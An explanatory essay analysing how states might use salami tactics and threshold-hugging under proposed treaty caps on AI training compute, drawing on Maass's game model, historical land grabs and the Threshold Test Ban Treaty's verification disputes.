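# Salami tactics and threshold-hugging under limits on AI training compute

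## What are salami tactics and threshold-hugging, and which limits on AI training do they concern?

Salami tactics are repeated small moves, each too minor to provoke a serious response, that add up to a large gain. The name refers to taking a salami one slice at a time, and strategists including Thomas Schelling and Richard Maass have applied the idea mainly to alliances and territory. Threshold-hugging is a related tactic in which a party stays just within a numerical limit and gets as much as possible out of what the limit allows. Both matter for artificial intelligence because several groups have proposed treaties that would cap the computing a state may use to train a model, and a state would know from such a cap exactly how far it could go before anyone responded.

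Suppose such a treaty forbids any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps in a computation). A state trains a model with 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, one percent under the cap. Over the next year, its engineers double training efficiency by cleaning up the data and improving the algorithm, and the state trains a second model with the same number of FLOP. With the first year's methods, that model would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap. After another doubling, a third run of the same size produces a model that would have taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP with those methods. Researchers call this adjusted figure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen date. The doublings here are hypothetical, though efficiency does improve from year to year. Every run complied with the treaty, but the state's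 rival, which signed it to hold models at roughly the level of the first run, now faces a model well beyond that level.

### Counting the arithmetic of training

FLOP counts the total floating-point operations in a computation, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip performs them. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

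Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) on an enormous body of text until it predicts well what comes next. Post-training is any training after that, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. It also uses FLOP, sometimes a great deal, but it changes no parameters and so falls outside a cap on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It draws the boundaries in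 much the same way, except that it counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training.

Developers estimate the compute of a pre-training run with a short formula, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (word fragments). The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to produce a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and roughly four more to work out how each parameter should change. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

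C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That matches the figure in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It is 38 times the cap in the example above. A run that fits under the cap might have 100 billion parameters and 1.65 trillion tokens, or 50 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. Both come to 9.9 × 10^23. The formula depends only on the product of parameters and tokens, and finding the better split between them is one way to get more from the same allowance.

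Post-training used to take little compute compared with pre-training. Erben and colleagues put the fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B at 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of its pre-training, and call this an educated guess. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step before answering, they put the share at about 20%. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, though, even Llama's fine-tuning would use up about a third of the limit.

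Limits on AI training count arithmetic operations (FLOP) as a proxy for what models can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late. Developers do know in advance how much compute they will use. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check compute without seeing a developer's secrets, that it rises with cost and so identifies the best-funded developers, and that it tracks performance. In a set of 231 language models, larger training runs clearly tended to produce better predictions of text. The link is looser for any single task. In their view, it has also weakened as developers have moved effort into post-training and inference, and better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. They still call compute the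 best proxy available. Because the proxy is imperfect, a state can seek more capability without using more counted FLOP.

### Four kinds of conduct

People often use "evading" a compute cap to describe four kinds of conduct that a treaty lawyer would treat very differently: staying just under the limit, becoming more efficient while under it, splitting up the work, and breaking the rule slightly.

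Training at 9.9 × 10^23 under a cap of 10^24 is lawful threshold-hugging, and taken alone it need not defeat the purpose of the rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research organisation behind the draft by Scher and colleagues, describes the main goal of its threshold as letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. A state that trains just under the threshold is therefore doing what the threshold was meant to allow. Threshold-hugging becomes a problem if the drafters set the threshold at the wrong level, or if the threshold stays fixed while the capability achievable below it grows.

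That growth comes from efficiency gains, which are also lawful under a bare cap because a better algorithm or a cleaner dataset adds no FLOP. Each improvement is ordinary engineering that the state would probably want anyway, but together they can entirely defeat the purpose of the cap. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds even create selective pressure towards compute-efficient techniques.

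Whether efficiency gains stay lawful depends on the treaty's other rules. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods as well as the size of runs. Under their draft, any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. The state in the opening example would therefore breach the treaty on its second run, unless the treaty's technical body had approved the new methods. This closes the gap in principle, but compliance is harder to verify. Chips are bulky, expensive and draw power, whereas an idea for a better algorithm may exist only in someone's mind. To find such ideas, the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means.

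Compute structuring means dividing or altering computing work so that no part crosses a limit that the whole would cross. The term comes from banking, where "structuring" means splitting a large cash deposit to stay under a reporting threshold. A state that wants to train one model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP might do four runs of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, each starting where the last one stopped. These runs would violate a limit on the total compute used to train a model, but if the limit applies to each run separately, they would comply with the rule's text while defeating its purpose.

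The draft treaty handles the crude version well. Either the four legs are really one run, which breaks the ban at 10^24, or the later legs are post-training, for which Scher and colleagues set a separate ban at 10^23. But as the article on training is worded, a series of shorter post-training runs, at 9.9 × 10^22 each, would stay under both bans however long the series went on, although inspectors would have to approve every run. The draft is more explicit about hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility, and a state may not break up a cluster to avoid this requirement. The article on training has no similar rule against breaking up a run.

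The last kind is the small breach, such as a run of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five percent over the limit but still a violation. If the state does it openly, the result is a fait accompli, a change made without the rival's consent. The rival must then accept the breach or try to reverse it at the risk of a crisis. Scher and colleagues leave no legal room for a trivial breach, because under their draft any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. Whether a government would act on that presumption over five percent is a political question that the wording of an agreement can't settle.

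With a hidden breach, the problem is instead detection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 730 days on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could lawfully stay unmonitored. On 1,000 H100s, it would take under twelve days at the chips' full rated speed, and somewhat longer in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that existing methods mostly detect facilities of about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A secret site could therefore break a cap of 10^24 FLOP and go undetected.

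Strictly, only structuring and small breaches count as slices of a salami tactic, because only they take something the other side did not mean to concede. Efficiency gains also accumulate, but each one is legitimate, so a rival can object only to the rule it signed, not to anything the other state did.

### The limits in law and in draft

Every compute threshold in current law applies to companies and imposes duties on those that cross it, without forbidding anything. Bans exist only in proposals for international agreements, and would bind states. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found numerical thresholds in four. One of those four proposals is Scher's, and the other three, all published in 2025, are by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

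| Instrument | Status | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; duties apply since August 2025 | 10^25, cumulative | Duties: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | Law; in force since January 2026 | 10^26, including fine-tuning | Duties: publish a safety framework, report incidents |
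| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Duties: publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Duty: report to the federal government |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | Forbidden |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^22 | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
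| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | 10^25 | Forbidden |
| Miotti and colleagues | Proposal | 10^27 | Forbidden |
| Miotti and colleagues | Proposal | 10^25 | Allowed with a licence |
| Aguirre | Proposal | 10^27 | Forbidden |
| Aguirre | Proposal | 10^25 | Allowed with a licence |

Miotti and Aguirre would also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second.

The proposed bans set caps that differ by a factor of a thousand. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow a run 26 times the size of Llama 3 405B's. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP, although they count between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, and a run of that size cost only around a million dollars. They chose such a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because they expected methods to improve before any treaty took effect. The cap therefore allows for some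 efficiency gains. How long that margin lasts depends on how fast methods improve and how well the research restrictions hold.

How hard a company tries to stay below a compute threshold depends a good deal on whether crossing it is banned or only triggers duties. In Europe, a company that stops short of 10^25 FLOP saves the cost of notification, evaluation, security and other duties. If a bigger model is worth more than that, the company will cross the threshold and comply. Stopping short does not guarantee an exemption, because the AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. Developers have certainly not all stayed below 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because the existing figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. This is weak evidence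 about threshold-hugging, though, because many of those models came out before the duties applied.

Crossing a reporting threshold means filing paperwork, whereas a state that exceeds a cap risks a response from its rival, which could be anything from a complaint to sabotage. A state that stops far below the cap gives up capability that the rival may gain instead. Both risks push states to stay just under the cap. A record of companies readily crossing a reporting threshold therefore gives little reason to expect states to exceed a cap, and companies staying just under such a threshold would not prove much about states either.

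Under a scheme with two thresholds, a state can train just below either one. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run just under 10^24 FLOP takes place with American and Chinese inspectors physically present, and either side's inspectors can refuse permission. A run just under 10^22 FLOP has no oversight, and sixteen H100s can complete it in about a week. Scher and colleagues regard models at that scale as innocuous so far, with current algorithms, but concede that research progress could change this. The lower threshold may be more attractive to a state that wants to improve its methods in secret.

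### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No international cap on AI training is in force, so no one has yet observed how a state behaves under one. The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, agreed at a Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). As of mid-November, the governments had not made public who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

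The U.S. and China have also discussed AI guardrails, even while President Trump rejected them in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that when Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

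The most specific commitment to come out of Shenzhen concerns weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule would limit how AI is used but leave both countries free to train models of any size. Bessent also said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead over China, so the US government does not seem to be preparing to accept a cap on training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

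## Why would a state move in small steps, and when does its rival let it?

No cap on AI training is in force, so the best evidence on why a state might erode one in small steps comes from older rivalries. In the late 1940s Mátyás Rákosi, the leader of Hungary's Communists, boasted that he had beaten his domestic opponents by pushing them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". The American strategist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), argues that many territories are not worth a war, so a threat to fight for them can easily sound like a bluff. An intruder can exploit that doubt by starting with something too small to provoke a reaction and increasing it "by imperceptible degrees", so that no single moment calls for the promised response. If it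 meets resistance, it can pretend that the trespass was accidental or unauthorised.

The lecture notes *credible commitments* describe a hypothetical Soviet campaign of this kind against West Berlin. After some border clashes, which Moscow blames on the imperialists, a Red Army division arrives, supposedly to keep things calm. The Soviets then cut the corridor to the city and call this an exercise of sovereignty. When West Berlin runs short of supplies, the East Germans offer to provide them, while Soviet tanks stop anyone else from doing so. At each step Washington has to ask whether this is an invasion and Moscow has a reason why it isn't, until the Soviets hold the city.

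A state can deter an all-out attack and still fail to deter faits accomplis, as the political scientist Dan Altman argued in slides for NSI (2018), a US research firm. He thinks that declaring a clear policy does not always solve the problem either. In his view, the best option is often a tripwire, a small force in the contested place whose presence would draw its government into a fight. He cites West Berlin as the precedent.

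*Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson, 2016) treats salami tactics as the gradual version of a fait accompli and contrasts them with Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which was a single decisive act. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, probably did not mean to bring on the Israeli invasion that followed.

### Two decisions

*Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) turns the idea into a formal model with two players, a state and its rival, each of which counts the other's gain as its own loss.

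The state moves first. If it does nothing, the status quo stays. If it acts, it pays a cost c, gains a slice worth s, and may expect further gains g later on. The rival then chooses. If it accepts, it loses s and expects to lose a further f in future. If it retaliates, it pays k, inflicts a punishment u on the state, and has a probability p of reversing the act. (Maass uses different letters.) Retaliation costs k and saves s + f with probability p, so the rival retaliates only if

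p(s + f) > k.

The state has to guess what the rival will do. If a is the probability that the rival accepts, the state should act when

(1 − p(1 − a))(s + g) > c + (1 − a)u.

The left side is what the state hopes to gain, discounted for the chance that the rival takes it back. The right side is the cost of acting plus the expected punishment. If the state is sure the rival will accept the move (a = 1), it needs only s + g > c. If it is sure the rival will retaliate (a = 0), it needs (1 − p)(s + g) > c + u. A state may therefore act even when it is sure of punishment, if the gain is large and the rival probably can't reverse the act.

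A state gets away with a slice only if k > p(c + f − g). Maass derives the five conditions that favour salami tactics from this inequality.

| Condition | In the formulas | How a state can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation would cost the rival a lot | high k | Threaten to hit back; call the target a core interest |
| The rival probably can't reverse the act | low p | Change the facts on the ground before the rival reacts |
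| The act is cheap | low c | Pick targets the rival cares little about; use sympathetic locals |
| The rival expects little more to follow | low f | Offer legal or moral reasons; blame third parties |
| The state expects more to follow | high g | Use each success to open up the next |

The last two conditions concern each side's view of the same future. The combined condition depends on f and g only through their difference, so slicing is most attractive to a state that knows it will continue while its rival thinks it will stop.

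### Ten slices of 15

Maass gives no numbers, so the ones that follow are invented. For simplicity, the losses from retaliation and the chance of reversal stay the same from one slice to the next.

Suppose the rival loses 10 whenever it retaliates (k = 10), and retaliation has an even chance of working (p = 0.5). The state takes a slice worth 15. If the rival expects nothing further, retaliation would save it 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 on average, which is less than 10, so it lets the slice go. It reasons the same way about each later slice, and after ten slices it has lost 150. If the state had tried to take all 150 at once, retaliation would have saved the rival 75 on average, so it would have retaliated.

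The problem with this story is that the rival never learns and sets f at zero every time, even after nine slices. Once it expects more than 5 in later losses, p(s + f) passes 10 and it should resist the first slice. For a rival that foresees all ten slices, f starts at 135, which makes early resistance worth 75. Resistance is still worth 15 at the ninth slice, with one more to come, so the rival should let only the tenth pass. A state that knows its rival foresees the series should not begin unless it is prepared to take the punishment.

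Slicing can work because the rival is unsure of the state's intent, but on these numbers uncertainty alone helps the state only a little. The rival accepts the first slice only if it puts the chance of the other nine below 5/135, or about 4%. If the cost of responding rises to k = 50, the rival accepts the first slice even if it thinks the other nine are 60% likely, yet it would still fight a single grab of 150. Slicing gets the state something extra only when retaliation costs the rival between 7.5 and 75. Below that range the rival would resist even an isolated slice, and above it the rival would let the state take everything at once.

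The slicer also benefits when its rival can't credibly commit to responding. The rival might announce in advance that it will answer every slice, however small. But when a slice arrives and looks isolated, answering it means losing 10 to prevent a loss of 7.5, and the state can work that out too. Maass adds that salami tactics exploit short time horizons. A government that cares only about losses before the next election sets f close to zero even if it foresees the whole series.

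### Florida, Crimea and the record of land grabs

Maass's first case is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. President Madison sent agents to encourage local revolts, then used the disorder as grounds to annex the district around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. When a band of so-called Patriots took Amelia Island in 1812, he publicly disavowed the agent who had organised them but privately told Georgia's governor not to make the Patriots return the land. In 1818 Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine, and President Monroe claimed that Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain, with its empire in revolt and no European power willing to help, ceded Florida in 1819. In return it got an American renunciation of Texas and a firm western boundary, though John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated that boundary, was trying to move it six years later.

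The Russian case illustrates both versions of the model. In 2008 Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war, presented this as self-defence, and met little retaliation. In 2014 soldiers without insignia took Crimea. This second seizure made further ones look more likely, and President Putin probably expected sanctions. On Maass's reading, he went ahead because he valued Crimea more than what he expected to lose and thought nobody would reverse the annexation. Russia's prime minister later put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion, though an unforeseen fall in oil prices had made their effect worse.

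Maass chose both cases because they fit the model closely, so they illustrate it better than they test it. He leaves for future work the cases in which a state could have used salami tactics but didn't.

Altman's data on territorial gains are the best source on how common such behaviour is. According to Maass, Altman found that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, also found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. These figures support the idea that states prefer taking things to demanding them and look for weak spots in the other side's line, but they are not evidence that slicing is common. In the same data, only a few pairs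 of states show repeated gains that resemble salami tactics, among them India and China around 1960 and the claimants to the Spratly Islands. Perhaps this is partly because, as the puzzle above would suggest, most victims do start to resist after a slice or two.

### Is it worth fighting over a slice?

Many strategists would say that the rival in the example overlooks the other states watching, which will all try the same thing if it gives way once. Game theorists studied this problem with a puzzle about a chain store that has branches in many towns, each with a competitor thinking of opening. The store threatens a price war against any competitor that does. If everyone knows that price wars lose the store money, the threat fails. The store won't fight in the last town, where there are no later competitors to deter, so fighting in the second-to-last town deters nobody either, and so on back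 to the first. But if there is a small chance that the store enjoys price wars, even a store that hates them may fight early on so that later competitors take it for one that enjoys them. Likewise, a government could have good reason to spend 10 answering a slice worth 15 if that deters the next nine slices or deters another state.

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, accepts this reasoning but also considers limits on resources. In his models, a central power faces two challengers one after the other. If its resources are limited, fighting the first to prove its resolve can leave it too weak to deter the second. Conceding to the first may then be the only way to deter the second. When fighting would use up enough resources, even resolute powers concede, so a concession no longer shows that a power lacks resolve. His historical examples are Imperial Britain, where selective concessions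 seem to have slowed the empire's decline, and Spain under Philip IV, where fighting for reputation hastened Spain's decline. He also notes that scholars have found only sketchy evidence that governments judge a state irresolute for backing down.

His argument applies even to a challenger that wants everything, as long as it asks for only a little each time. Conceding only postpones the fight, but a state that conserves its strength may last longer than one that fights at once. The argument does not apply to a challenger that could destroy its rival in a single round.

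Treisman's case for conceding depends on there being several challengers, but a compute cap agreed between the United States and China would have one that mattered far more than the rest. That favours early resistance. However, the two countries have other disputes, and the means of responding may be limited. If a government uses its best access to a rival's computer networks to punish a five-percent overrun, it may not have that access when a much larger run begins.

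### What an exact number cures

In Altman's theory, a red line invites faits accomplis if it has any of four weaknesses. It may be imprecise, so that nobody knows exactly where it is. It may be arbitrary, with no meaningful difference between a step just over it and one just short of it. It may be incomplete, leaving another way to do what it was meant to prevent. Or the side that drew it may have no good way to verify a crossing.

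A limit of 10^24 FLOP is precise, although measurement error blurs it somewhat in practice. The drawback of precision is that the other side knows exactly how much it can take. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that deterrence doesn't need precise lines drawn in advance and that ambiguity can be an asset. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Tax law, by contrast, largely avoids vague standards such as "reasonable", and Hendrycks and Khoja think this makes it especially fragile. The grid example is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The comparison with tax law is apt, though, because tax advisers routinely help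 clients stay just within legal thresholds.

A vague line discourages threshold-hugging but makes salami slicing easier, while a numerical line does the reverse, at least as far as precision goes. Hendrycks and Khoja defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme in which states deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. One trigger would be fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this line invites salami slicing. AI speeds up AI research a little more with each model, so there may never be a step at which a government could convincingly announce that its rival had crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that continuing talks can sharpen a vague line, but they concede that a trigger such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vacuous to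 deter anyone.

A numerical limit is still arbitrary, because nothing happens to a model between 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for ordinary business. A round power of ten stands out slightly from nearby numbers, but existing proposals use different ones. A leader who wanted to respond forcefully to a five-percent overrun would have to explain why exceeding that number justified a crisis.

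An exact line can still be incomplete. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised the US administration for singling out uranium enrichment above 90 percent as the decisive sign of an Iranian bomb. By naming no other sign, the administration gave the impression that it would tolerate warhead design and testing. A compute cap alone has the same gap, since it covers neither better algorithms nor heavier use of a finished model. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that governments prefer tangible indicators and so neglect the other side's goals, which determine what any allowance in a treaty means. In terms of the inequality, the rival can learn something about s from a FLOP count, but almost nothing about f.

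Verification is the remaining weakness. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's AI progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Compute is easier to observe than capability, so MIRI would draw the lines earlier, around advanced chip-making or the concentration of chips in data centres. MIRI also argues that deterrence without a treaty is circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but can only get them by threatening its rival over a line it can't yet monitor. A treaty solves this problem at declared sites if both sides accept inspectors from the start, but not at undeclared ones.

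### The five conditions in AI training

A compute cap differs most from a border in how hard it is to reverse a state's gains. A trained model's parameters are stored in a file. At 16-bit precision, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Once copies exist in several places, destroying the data centre that produced them doesn't undo the training, and the engineers still know which methods worked. Sabotage during a training run does more, but MIRI expects developers to restart from their last good copy. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, which probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence in general could slow progress at the frontier for a while but probably could not stop it for good, because efficiency gains and hardware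 keep accumulating until developers no longer need big data centres to go further.

In the worked example, this means a much lower p. At p = 0.05 and k = 10, the rival accepts any loss up to 200, which is more than the whole salami. A state that could finish a run before anyone interfered would therefore have little need to slice, because it could do one large run and present the finished model. Small steps help it mainly before and during training, while the rival can still stop the work, and that window may be only about two weeks. After training, the rival could still attack or embargo the chips the state needs to use the model. It could also punish the state without hoping to reverse anything, as the West did over Crimea.

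Retaliating with overt attacks on data centres risks escalation, and MIRI doubts that governments would have the will to do it. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident, citing lax security at most AI companies and fragile chip supply chains, and they propose a series of responses that starts small. If they are right, k is lower than it looks, at least for the first responses. The step itself costs the state only about a million dollars, which it may earn back by selling access to the model.

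Each slice also has a commercial explanation, which is often true. AI companies train models for their own reasons, so the state doesn't have to invent distance between itself and them, as Madison did with his agents. MIRI notes that capabilities advance broadly, so a model built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whatever its makers intended. The rival therefore can't infer much about intent from such a model. The state also has good reason to expect further gains, since methods learned on one run carry over to the next and a better model can help build its successor.

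The conditions so far favour the slicer, but the rival's fear of what comes next can work against it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to regard a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their existence. If a government believed that, f would be very large. With f = 1,000, retaliation is worth about 50 to the rival even at p = 0.05, five times what it loses by retaliating. Whether a rival lets slices pass therefore depends heavily on whether it sees an overrun as one more commercial model or as a step towards being dominated. The commercial explanation helps the slicer because it pushes the rival towards the first view.

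### A run takes nothing from the rival

Maass assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. This fits territory well, since Spain lost Mobile when Madison annexed it. In AI it holds only for relative position, because a state that trains a model doesn't take any models away from its rival. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* emphasizes the gap between the United States and China. On its account, superintelligence has no discrete threshold, and China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its capabilities always stay nearly as good as American ones.

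The rival can therefore do the same thing, an option Spain lacked. If both states train just under the cap and improve their methods at the same pace, neither loses ground, so neither has much reason to retaliate. But the cap can still fail completely at its purpose. If the treaty exists because models beyond a certain capability are dangerous to everyone, including whoever builds them, then two states that match each other step for step will both reach that danger. The inequality leaves out this shared danger because it includes only what the rival loses to the state.

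The analogy also fails because Spain never agreed to lose Mobile, whereas the rival agreed to every run below the cap when it signed the treaty. The rival can retaliate against a run of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP and call it enforcement, because that run exceeds the cap, but retaliating against a run of 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP would break the agreement, however capable the resulting model.

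## How does uncertain measurement blur the limit?

Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a state can call its response to a rival's run of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP enforcement only if it can tell that run from a permitted one of 9.9 × 10^23, and from outside it usually can't. Any estimate carries some error, so a government that doesn't want to accuse an innocent party has to let readings slightly above the limit pass, within a range called the tolerance band. In practice the limit is the written number plus the band, and a state that knows how well its rival can measure also knows roughly how wide the band is.

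### False accusations and missed breaches

Suppose the rival can estimate the size of a run to within a factor of two. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, uses this to mean that the true value lies between half the estimate and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. The cap is 10^24 FLOP, and the state trains right up to it. Errors are as likely to be high as low, so a rival that objects to every estimate above the cap will accuse a compliant state half the time. If the rival waits for an estimate above 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the chance of a false accusation falls to 2.5%, but the chance of catching a run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP is only 21%.

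| The rival objects to readings above | Accuses a run exactly at the cap | Catches a run of 1.5 × 10^24 | Catches a run of 2 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | 50% | 87% | 97.5% |
| 1.5 × 10^24 | 13% | 50% | 79% |
| 2 × 10^24 | 2.5% | 21% | 50% |

Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake. With a measurement error factor of 1.3, the rival can object when its estimate reaches 1.3 × 10^24, still accuse a compliant state only 2.5% of the time, and catch 86% of runs at 1.5 × 10^24. Even then, it would object to a 5% overrun only about 5.5% of the time. The figures assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

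The chance that an accusation is correct also depends on how common cheating is. If nine runs in ten stop exactly at the cap and the tenth goes to 1.5 × 10^24, a rival whose estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, and who objects whenever an estimate exceeds 1.5 × 10^24, will be wrong in about seven accusations out of ten.

The state can't simply treat the band as extra allowance, though, because it doesn't know which way a random error will go. A run of 2 × 10^24 has a one-in-40 chance of being measured below the cap and the same chance of being measured above 4 × 10^24. The Office of Technology Assessment made this point about nuclear tests and added that the odds worsen with repetition. Two tests at twice the limit would have only a one-in-1,600 chance of both being measured as legal. Systematic errors, which always go the same way, are more useful to a cheat, provided the cheat knows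 about them and the other side doesn't.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem for more than a decade. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. The limit took effect only in March 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test bigger warheads first. Neither ratified the treaty at the time, but both said they would observe it.

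Weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly. After the Soviets raised the idea of a "mistakes" understanding, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. The Federation of American Scientists' history, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, reproduces the text, which doesn't define "slight". The Americans left it undefined deliberately. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brent Scowcroft (1976) instructed the US ambassador not to commit to any permissible size of breach and confirmed that the United States would test at design yields up to 150 kilotons. The United States would therefore hug the threshold while reviewing each Soviet breach for signs of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

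Both sides expected to check compliance with seismometers. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula that fits large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95,

where m is the magnitude of the seismic waves that travel through the body of the Earth. After 1976 the largest Soviet tests rose to a magnitude of about 6.2, which the formula converts to roughly 630 kilotons, four times the limit. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold, solid rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it. American scientists had reason to expect such a discrepancy, because in 1965 the Nevada formula had turned an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska into one of 300 kilotons.

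The remedy is to subtract a correction from m before using the formula, and the dispute was over its size. A correction of 0.2 lowers the 630 kilotons to about 355, 0.35 lowers it to 230, and 0.45 lowers it to 173. In 1977 the US government adopted 0.2, although Evernden and Marsh estimated the right figure for Kazakhstan at about 0.45. According to van der Vink and Paine, the official review panel wanted to be sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests. In effect, it chose to miss fewer breaches but make more false accusations.

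Jimmy Carter's administration had protested privately. Ronald Reagan's administration then reported a "likely violation" to Congress, though it called the evidence ambiguous and admitted that it had reached no definitive conclusion (Reagan Library, 1984). It repeated the charge in a second report (Reagan Library, 1985). When members of Congress asked the head of the arms control agency in 1988 to explain the finding, he treated American uncertainty as evidence against the Soviets, answering that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

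The technical evidence suggested otherwise. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. All the Soviet readings fell within the scatter expected from a country that complied. But even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated 155 to 195 kilotons for the five largest Soviet tests, which they thought could reflect small breaches or errors in the formula. The seismic record is consistent with a country testing up to the limit, though it can't rule out a few slight overruns.

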